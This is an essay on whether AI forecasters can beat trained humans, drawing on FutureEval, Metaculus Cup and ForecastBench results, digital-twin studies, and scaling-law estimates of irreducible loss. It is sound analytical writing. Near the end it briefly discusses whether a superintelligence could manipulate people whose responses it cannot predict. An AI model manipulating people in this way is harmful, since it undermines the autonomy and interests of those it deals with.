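In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. They think much of the error in many other tasks is unavoidable because the events involved are partly random, and that people already do about as well as that randomness allows.

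Forecasting is one of their two examples (persuasion is the other). They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They have in mind particularly teams of people, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They add that they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.)

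This combines a prediction about who will win with a bolder explanation of why. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute what they call "irreducible error" to chance alone, not to missing facts. If trained people are close to the limit set by chance, they already forecast elections almost as well as an omniscient predictor. An AI that merely matched them would do so too, although it would still often be wrong.

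### Ten professionals against ten bots

The cleanest test of the prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its FutureEval tournaments compare bots with professional forecasters on identical questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before mid-March. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

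Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into a single team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It did the same for the ten bots that had scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it)

Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If the event happens, the bots score −13. If it doesn't, they score +41, because they gave that outcome a 30% chance and the professionals gave it only 20%. An average score of zero means the teams did equally well.

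The last column of this table converts the average scores into probabilities. It shows the probability the bots would typically have given to the true outcome of a yes-or-no question when the professionals gave it 50%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
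| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

In the latest figures, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 93% of the time.

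The teams may still differ in skill despite the tie. Based on Wilson's p-value, the true gap could be roughly six points in either direction. The spring result was somewhat more precise, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Metaculus would have needed nearly 1,300 questions instead of 99 to narrow that interval to one point either side. The bots have clearly caught up a great deal since the second quarter of 2025, but neither tournament was precise enough to detect a small advantage for either side.

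The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions but still nearly lost overall, because the bots' wins tended to be larger. This can easily happen under the scoring rule. If the professionals say 97% and the bots say 95%, the professionals gain two points when the event happens but lose 51 when it doesn't, so one such loss cancels about 25 such gains.

The bots' performance also varied by question type. In spring they beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into this, because there were only 21 numerical questions of the main kind and nine multiple-choice ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about geopolitical events such as elections, so an average that includes questions about car deliveries tests it only indirectly.

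These results are also for the best bots, not typical ones. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and six were in the top ten of the combined ranking, so the other four finished behind at least four bots.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and machines. On September 5th 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants had to predict, for instance, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much a barrel of Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His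 bot beat those of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

This result is striking, but it is weaker evidence than FutureEval about whether AI can outperform trained people. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and they compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The Cup also awards the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest, so a bot that answers every question on the first day and revises its answers whenever there is news can score higher than an equally skilled person who has less time to update forecasts.

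Participation matters a lot in such rankings. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished in the top 3% of the spring 2026 Cup, at 33rd of 1,130 entrants. But only 54 entrants had forecast on most of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among them, in the bottom half.

Luck also affects the results, because each Cup has only about fifty questions. In spring, humans took the top two places and an AI came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written after those results, judged humans and AIs to be evenly matched. The next Cup began on August 28th and runs until January 1st 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no winner yet.

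Some developers have also made money by betting against human traders. One of the people behind Preseen, a forecasting start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is like winning about 16 double-or-nothing bets in a row, which has a chance of roughly 1 in 65,000 if each bet is a coin toss. His skill may well be real, but if a million people bet that recklessly, about 15 of them would do as well by luck. FutureSearch, another start-up, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September, but that period is too short to distinguish skill from luck with much confidence.

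### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions are generated from data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It reports a Brier Index, which is

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

after an adjustment for how hard the questions were. On this scale, Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

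In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. On market questions it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. By August its index on these questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). The difference could easily be due to luck.

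The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the Institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound and bears directly on a prediction about teams. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

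Good Judgment also asks whether the leading systems are really forecasting. ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price for each market question, so a system could do respectably by repeating it. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus calculated that copying the market price would earn an index of about 70.9. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the entrants, because it uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, while they saw a price from ten days earlier. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each looks better than the market when tested alone.

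The Institute also runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. Their median index on market questions was 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. These simple models lack the leading systems' research tools, so the result doesn't apply to Cassi's system. But it shows how much of a forecaster's apparent ability can come from the information it is given. Here the most useful information was the price, which summarised what many other forecasters believed.

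### What survives of the prediction

The prediction has held so far on a narrow reading, because nobody has shown that AI meaningfully outperforms a team of trained people at forecasting world events. The most recent FutureEval tournaments were ties, the Cup did not test teams, and ForecastBench uses old human forecasts.

AI has already beaten some good human forecasters, which rules out the stronger reading that it would not beat them at all. An AI has won an open contest against hundreds of people, and several bots have finished above individual professionals. In July, Good Judgment said that Metaculus's professionals always led "by a large margin", but this is no longer true. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. A year earlier, he had thought they could not compete with the best people on social and political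 questions. He works with Preseen, but the FutureEval scores support the same conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not outperform a human team with simple automated tools may also become harder to test. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI as another professional who helps him. A team that uses the best AI forecaster as a tool can always match it by copying its answers, so the prediction would then be true however capable AI became.

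The explanation that people are near the limit chance sets on prediction has much less support. If it were right, the bots' scores against the professionals should level off around zero, and they have been close to zero for two tournaments. But the scores would also be close to zero if bots and professionals read the same news and lacked the same private information, or if the bots were passing the human level and still improving. Two tournaments are too few to tell which explanation is right.

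In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a related argument, that simple statistical models may already be close to the best possible. A study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets around 2010 had errors only 3% smaller than those of simple models for sports, and 6% smaller for films. Alexander notes that these figures refer to root-mean-square error, not how often each method was right. He thinks it more likely, at about 70%, that there is room for improvement.

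That measure makes useful knowledge look small. Someone who gives both sides in every match a 50% chance has a root-mean-square error of 0.5, while someone who knows each time which side has a 62% chance of winning has an error of 0.485, only 3% lower. Yet at even odds the second person would make an average profit of 24 pence on every pound they bet. A 3% improvement over a simple model can therefore be a substantial gain in knowledge, though it doesn't show how much more there is to know.

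AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander extrapolates too readily from the bots' recent progress, and that he gives *AI as Normal Technology* too much credit even if some forecasting error is irreducible. This seems partly right, since almost everyone agrees that some error is irreducible, and the dispute is about whether people have already removed the rest.

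### Simulating particular people

Forecasting contests about world events provide little evidence about whether AI can predict individuals. Several research groups have tested this by having a language model answer questions as a particular person would.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues published *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer, as the interviewee, questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

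The simulations gave the same answer as the person about 69% of the time, while the people repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. Simulations based only on basic demographic facts and political ideology reached 71% on this adjusted scale, so the interview helped, but much of the accuracy came from those basic facts. The interview-based simulations were less accurate at predicting behavior in games with real money, where the adjusted figure was 66%.

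The simulations did better with groups. The researchers repeated five published experiments with the human participants and replicated four of the five effects. The same four effects appeared among the simulated participants, and effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, though that figure comes from only five experiments. A simulation can get a third of a person's answers wrong and still give a good average if its mistakes about different people cancel out.

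In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues released *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for building "digital twins" of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and economic behaviour. The twins predicted people's answers to questions the researchers had held back with about 72% accuracy. When people answered the same questions twice, their first answers predicted their second with about 82% accuracy, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own earlier answers.

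In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues then gave the twins a harder test. They compared people's answers with their twins' answers in 19 new studies, often on topics that the original questions had not covered. The twins were about 75% accurate, roughly the same as simulations based on demographic facts alone. The correlation between people's answers and those of their own twins was only about 0.2.

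Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because the twins get partial credit for near misses. Suppose people rate a product from 1 to 5, and a third each choose 2, 3 and 4. If accuracy is 100% minus the size of the miss as a share of the scale, a twin that always answers 3 will be 83% accurate, even though its answer reflects only the average opinion of the product and not how people differ.

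Correlation measures the second kind of knowledge. A correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.04, even with the best possible rescaling of the twins' answers. This is close to the median of 0.03 for the hundreds of outcomes in the Fragile Families data, although the survey models were predicting six years ahead and the twins were predicting only what someone would answer now. The detailed personal data helped, since twins that had it correlated better with their human counterparts than the demographic simulations did. But the twins' answers varied less than real people's, so they would be a poor guide to how many people hold unusual views.

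Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers further trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. They held back some participants' records for testing. Given what one of these participants had done so far, Centaur assigned a probability to each possible next choice.

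Centaur beat the specialised models psychologists had built for these tasks in all but one of the experiments tested. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models. Centaur therefore typically gave about a 64% chance to the choice the person made, while the specialised models gave it about 57%. When Centaur played through one learning task on its own, its simulated players used a mix of strategies like that of a human population, with some planning ahead and others repeating whatever choice had just been rewarded.

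These are short, artificial tasks, and Centaur's input included the person's behavior up to each choice. Even so, its predictions were far from certain. Some of that uncertainty may exist because the person was choosing almost at random between options they liked equally.

### Why people's own consistency is not a ceiling

Dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's consistency with themselves is a fair way to allow for careless answers, but a score of 100% would not mean perfect prediction.

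Suppose that Maria leans towards "yes" on some question and would say so on nine days out of ten. If her answers on different days are independent, the chance that two of them agree is

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A model that knew which way Maria leaned would always predict "yes" and be right 90% of the time, making it 110% as accurate as her own earlier answer. A person's earlier answer is not the best forecast of their later one, because it also reflects whatever happened to sway them on the first day.

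A predictor might do better still by knowing more than which way Maria leans. On the day she says "no", she may have just read an article or misread the question. An omniscient predictor would know this, and could be right every time if chance played no part in her answer. In Maria's case, a simulation might score 85% on the adjusted scale, or about 70% in absolute terms, while the highest possible accuracy was anywhere from 90% to 100%. The retest measures how much her answers vary, but not how much of that variation has knowable causes.

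People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it two weeks earlier, which can make them look easier to predict than they are. If Maria did this, her answers would be more consistent even though her opinion was no firmer, and the simulation would look worse by comparison.

### Measuring the distance to an omniscient predictor

The same difficulty applies to contests with human forecasters. If an AI and a professional answer the same question with the same information, chance and missing facts cost them equally, so only their learning errors can differ:

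AI's score − professional's score = AI's learning error − professional's learning error

So a tie between two forecasters shows at most that they used their shared information about equally well. Dominus found that the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions from 2024. An omniscient predictor might have scored 0 on those questions, or almost as badly as the superforecasters did, and comparing two limited forecasters can't show which.

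If the AI clearly outscores earlier forecasters on enough questions, this proves that they had not reached the limit of what can be predicted. The Hindustan Times suggests that continued improvement may reveal how much of the future is unknowable and how much is just not known yet. But if improvement stopped, that would not show that the remaining error was due to chance.

Researchers could find out more by giving the same forecaster different information. Comparing the baseline models with and without market prices is a simple example. A better experiment would use facts that existed but were secret when the forecast was made, such as a decision a cabinet had already taken. If giving the AI these facts greatly improved its forecasts, a large part of its original error came from missing information rather than chance. The researchers would have to choose the facts without looking at the outcomes,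 because with hindsight they could always find some document that pointed to what happened.

Giving the forecaster more recent information would be a worse way to answer the question. On ForecastBench, market prices ten days newer had a better Brier score (0.0767) than the older ones (0.0843). Some of the improvement may come from facts that someone could have found ten days earlier, but some may come from chance events in between that no forecaster could have foreseen.

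The most direct method is to run the same situation many times. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A researcher can load a saved game, play it again repeatedly and see the whole range of outcomes. Suppose that one player wins 70% of the replays. Then the best expected Brier score for anyone who knows everything in the saved game, but not how the players' later choices or the dice will fall, is 0.21. If an AI averages 0.24 on such games, researchers can say that 0.03 of its error was avoidable. (A predictor that could also read the computer's random numbers and the players' minds might score 0, so the answer still depends on which facts count as part of the present.)

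The game also lets researchers change one thing and see what difference it makes. This is useful because ordinary contests test only a narrow part of what an omniscient predictor could do. Such a predictor could also say how an election result would affect the economy, or what the world will be like in 25 years. About a year before the article appeared, the Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than at ordinary ones. Good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them over decades.

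Human and AI forecasters can make the same mistake, even about events less than a year away. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A single surprise doesn't discredit a 5% forecast, but Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If so, an AI could match the best human forecasters on this subject and still share most of their error.

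## What limits on prediction mean for scaling and general intelligence

Most AI forecasters run on language models, which get much of their knowledge from learning to predict how a piece of text continues. They have improved at this partly through scaling, which means making a model larger, training it on more data and using more computation. People disagree about whether scaling alone can produce general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as people do. Both sides of that dispute discuss limits on prediction.

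### Guessing the next word

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens.

The score for each guess, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.61. Suppose that after a certain context each token follows with a true probability p, and that the model gives it the probability q. Summing over all the possible tokens,

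average loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first term is the entropy of the text given its context. Even a model that knew every true probability would have this much loss. The second term is the loss added by the model's errors, which is zero only if q equals p for every token. These terms correspond to the irreducible error and learning error described earlier, but with a different way of scoring.

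Suppose that in a collection of novels, the words "I'd like a cup of" are followed by "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. The entropy of the next word is 0.673 nats. A model that assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% has an average loss of 0.778 nats, which is 0.105 above the entropy. Now suppose that each character always asks for the same drink, and that an earlier page mentions which. The entropy is then zero for a model that can read that page, even though the characters haven't changed.

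The entropy can be low even when the context doesn't contain the answer. "Lima" nearly always follows "The capital of Peru is", so a model that doesn't know this falls short of the best possible prediction, and more training can fix this. A model can learn any fact or skill that shows up regularly in text, but it can't learn from training which drink a new character prefers if nothing in the context gives a clue.

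### What scaling removes

The best-known formula for the effect of scaling comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this curve to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers interpret E as the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from limited training. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

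They then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

so E accounts for 87% of the loss. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. An infinitely large model with infinite training text would still have a loss of 1.69, which corresponds to about 18%.

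Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found a mistake in these estimates (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart, fitted the curve again and got an E of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The table shows what both fits imply. Each of the first two steps down the table multiplies the computation by about 100, because training takes roughly 6ND operations.

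| Parameters and training tokens | Loss (Hoffmann and colleagues) | Part above E | Loss (Besiroglu and colleagues) | Part above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 10 times as many of each | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| 100 times as many of each | 1.75 | 0.06 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 0 | 1.82 | 0 |

For Chinchilla, the two versions differ by only 2% on the total loss but by more than a third on the amount that scaling could remove.

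E is hard to estimate because it is the level at which the curve would flatten out, far beyond any model the researchers trained. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other versions of the curve that matched four published sets of training results at least as well as a standard fit. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the models used to fit it.

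This problem affects the formula's main practical use less. Developers use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text, and the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that E drops out of that calculation.

E also depends on the text, because some text is more predictable than other text, and on how the text is split into tokens, because longer tokens usually have a higher loss per token. For C4, a large collection of web pages, a fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) implies an E of about 1.87.

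Above all, E depends on what the context contains. Hoffmann and colleagues define it for a predictor that sees only the preceding tokens, up to a maximum number. Compared with an omniscient predictor, such a predictor has two sources of loss:

entropy given the context = entropy given every present fact + what the missing facts would reveal about the next token

The omniscient predictor has only the first term on the right, so in a deterministic world it would always give the correct token a probability of 100%. Even a language model that scaling had made perfect would typically give it only about 18%, if the original estimate of E is accurate.

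Developers can lower the entropy by putting more information into the context, as forecasting systems do when they search the news before answering a question. Making the model larger or training it for longer does not add information to the context.

### Does human writing set a ceiling?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, disputes the claim that a model trained on human writing cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. He argues mainly that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the two primes. To predict the primes after reading the product, a model would have to factor it. Similarly, scientists can write the results section of a paper by reading their instruments, while a model predicting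 that section has to work out what the instruments showed. Yudkowsky concludes that the task the models are trained for is "harder than being an actual human".

*Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, argues that if a language model's loss kept falling, the model would in the limit have to learn every pattern that language represents, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. On this view, a model could learn abilities beyond those of the most capable author in its training data.

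These arguments refute the idea that predicting human text must stop rewarding greater ability once a model reaches the human level. They don't show how far any real model will get. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that GPT-4, then the newest model, was nowhere near the limit of its task, so the difficulty of doing the task perfectly revealed little about the model. One example from the discussion is a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Playing perfectly would require breaking the code, but a player who wins a third of the games, as random play would, has shown no sign of being able to break it.

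The list of primes also shows a weakness in the scaling formula. Once the product has been given, the primes are certain, so their entropy is zero and all of the loss on them is shortfall. But if every model in a study fails to factor large numbers, the fitted curve will include that loss in E. An estimate of E may therefore include loss on text that is too hard to compute as well as text that nobody could predict from the context.

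Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that gives a 20% probability to the next nonsense word someone will make up, perhaps after reading everything that person has posted on social media. The posts would help if they contained clues to the word. If the word depended on something in the person's brain that had left no trace in the posts, greater intelligence would not make up for the missing information.

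Conjecture's essay acknowledges that "irreducible entropy" might lie above the "AGI threshold", meaning that the data and the context contain too little information for some predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires. Its author had not seen enough evidence of this to stop worrying.

A large E is not such evidence, because average loss is a poor measure of ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and that a better model gives those answers a probability of 90% instead of 10%. Its reasoning would be much better, but its average loss would be only 0.002 lower, or about 0.1% of Chinchilla's. The loss that scaling can't remove could come mostly from arbitrary choices, such as whether a novelist names the next character Anna or Emma, while the small part that scaling can remove could depend on most of the useful skills.

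### Landgrebe and Smith's case against general AI

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that complexity makes general AI impossible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. No one can model such a system mathematically well enough to run the model on a computer.
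3. A machine with human-level intelligence would need a model of this kind.
4. Such a machine is therefore impossible.

Much of Landgrebe and Smith's support for the second step concerns obstacles similar to those that make human lives hard to predict. Complex systems may be chaotic, they respond to their surroundings, and their parts and interactions change. Statistical methods learn from samples of past behaviour, and Landgrebe and Smith think no sample can represent a system that keeps changing in this way.

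Even if nobody can model a brain accurately, the third step does not follow. Forecasting what a particular brain will do next is different from building something that can do what brains are useful for. A language model can write a good letter of condolence without predicting what any particular person would have written.

Heninger and Johnson draw a more cautious conclusion from the same concern. Simulating a whole brain is one way to build a general intelligence, so building one can be no harder than that simulation. They argue that if chaos makes the simulation much harder than people expected, those people should give more weight to the possibility that general AI is extremely hard to build. This is reasonable for someone whose confidence rested on brain simulation, but it should matter less to someone who expects general AI to be built another way.

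Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that brains reliably achieve things that would be wildly improbable by accident, such as getting people to the moon and keeping them alive in Antarctica. He argued that there must be some understandable reason for this, and that programmers could write code that works on the same principles. He said chaos cannot be the reason, because it offers no predictable benefits beyond those of a random number generator, which any computer can have. He accepted that chaos might make it impossible to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thought it would be crazy to expect that anyway.

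This seems right about skills that work reliably, although it doesn't show how hard the principles will be to find. Since the book appeared, AI has also solved one of the Millennium Problems. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a narrow and unusually orderly field, but their third step becomes less plausible each time AI learns a demanding task without a model of the brain.

### How far above people the limits lie

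Another argument is that machines may reach human level but could not go far beyond it. According to Sotala's summary of it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the world is so unpredictable that looking further ahead takes exponentially more resources, so extra intelligence soon brings little benefit. He agrees that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that people are close to them.

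He argues partly from biology. Human intelligence is limited by the size of the birth canal, the energy that brains use and the speed of signals between neurons, none of which has anything to do with how predictable the world is. It would therefore be a coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful just at the human level. He also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people who imagine how a situation will develop tend to use only about three causes and six steps. A computer could keep track of thousands.

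In one large forecasting project, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than the other participants were 100 days before it. Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else, so a large gain in foresight may not require an exponential increase in effort. The gap in accuracy shows that most people were well short of the limit on prediction. It doesn't show how close the superforecasters were to that limit, and neither does the fact that AI systems have recently matched them.

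As Byrnes pointed out, a capable agent can also choose plans that don't depend on difficult predictions. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that people prepare for whatever weather comes as well as forecasting it. A sound roof, for example, keeps out rain even if nobody predicted it.

Reacting quickly is another option. According to Sotala, superforecasters have shown no ability to predict shocks like the September 11th attacks, but once a shock has happened, they can predict some of its consequences, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

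*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos "tend to prove too much". If achieving goals required predicting the world, and chaos made the world unpredictable, then people could not achieve their goals either, but they plainly can. Anyone making the argument needs to show that chaos interferes with the particular predictions a task requires.

Heninger and Johnson suggest that a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people whose responses it could not predict. One reader replied that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time. Both could be right, since talking someone into a bad purchase takes much less foresight than controlling what they do for years.

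### From unpredictable lives to the limits of scaling

The poor results of the life-prediction studies do not by themselves show that scaling will fail to yield general intelligence. That conclusion also assumes that a general intelligence would have to predict individual lives much better than those studies did. People are the usual standard for general intelligence, and they do not predict that well. For example, Charles's mother lived with him and did not foresee the term he spent playing video games in the basement.

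The premise would be more plausible if general intelligence required planning the course of a whole society in detail, since limits on predicting people might well make that impossible. Sotala uses a less demanding definition, in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can learn, from few observations, which of its actions will best achieve its goals. To treat a patient, for example, a doctor needs to know which treatment is likely to help but doesn't need to predict whom the patient will marry.

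The facts missing from the surveys may be a poor guide to what is missing from text, although a defender of the inference could instead argue that one is a sign of the other. Many of the skills that make up general intelligence leave patterns in the writing of millions of people, whereas the kindness of Lola's neighbour may have left no record. In mathematics, no relevant facts are missing, because the axioms determine whether a proof is valid. The only obstacles are finding the right method and having enough computing power. This helps explain how AI could solve a Millennium Problem while the typical outcome in the Fragile Families data remained almost unpredictable.

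None of this shows that scaling will succeed. It could fail because useful text runs out, because models cannot learn from experience as efficiently as people do, or because some skills leave too few traces in the data. The life-prediction studies don't test any of these possibilities.

### What counts as scaling alone

Recent progress does not test scaling alone either. On December 4th 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computation) had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Kaplan led an influential study of scaling in 2020, so one would not expect him to play down its importance.

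He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³, so these models used at most about 170 times as much computation. According to the original version of the formula, scaling up Chinchilla's size and data equally to use that much would lower its loss only from 1.94 to about 1.80.

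Better methods can change the numbers that the formula treats as fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for ways to increase α and β. If a new method raised β from 0.28 to 0.30 and left everything else the same, the data term for a model like Chinchilla would fall from 0.163 to 0.093. Getting the same reduction without the new method would take more than seven times as much text. The formula doesn't cover other improvements, such as rewarding a model for solving problems after it has learned to predict text, or letting it use a search engine.

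So even if developers build a general intelligence soon, that will not show that scaling alone was enough, and AI will not necessarily have reached a limit if pure scaling fails. Scaling and better methods are hard to separate in practice because researchers need computation to discover and test those methods. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### From general intelligence to omniscience

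The opposite inference, from "scaling yields general intelligence" to "AI will predict like an omniscient being", needs a further premise. A general intelligence would have to have, or be able to get, all the facts that matter to an outcome, and work out what follows from them in time. General intelligence doesn't guarantee this, since people have it and cannot reliably predict a coin toss.

Even much greater intelligence would not guarantee predictions as good as an omniscient being's. Byrnes describes an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually capable and conscientious people, all thinking at a hundred times normal speed and operating trillions of robots around the world. He says it would be far more powerful than humanity, but not omniscient. Its forecasts would still be limited by the facts it had.

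A generally intelligent AI could gather more facts by building better instruments or asking people about their plans, and it could run experiments to find simpler rules. General intelligence would therefore help with premise 2 as well as premises 3 and 4, and such an AI would probably predict many things that now seem unpredictable. How close it came to an omniscient predictor on each question would still depend on how hard the missing facts were to get.
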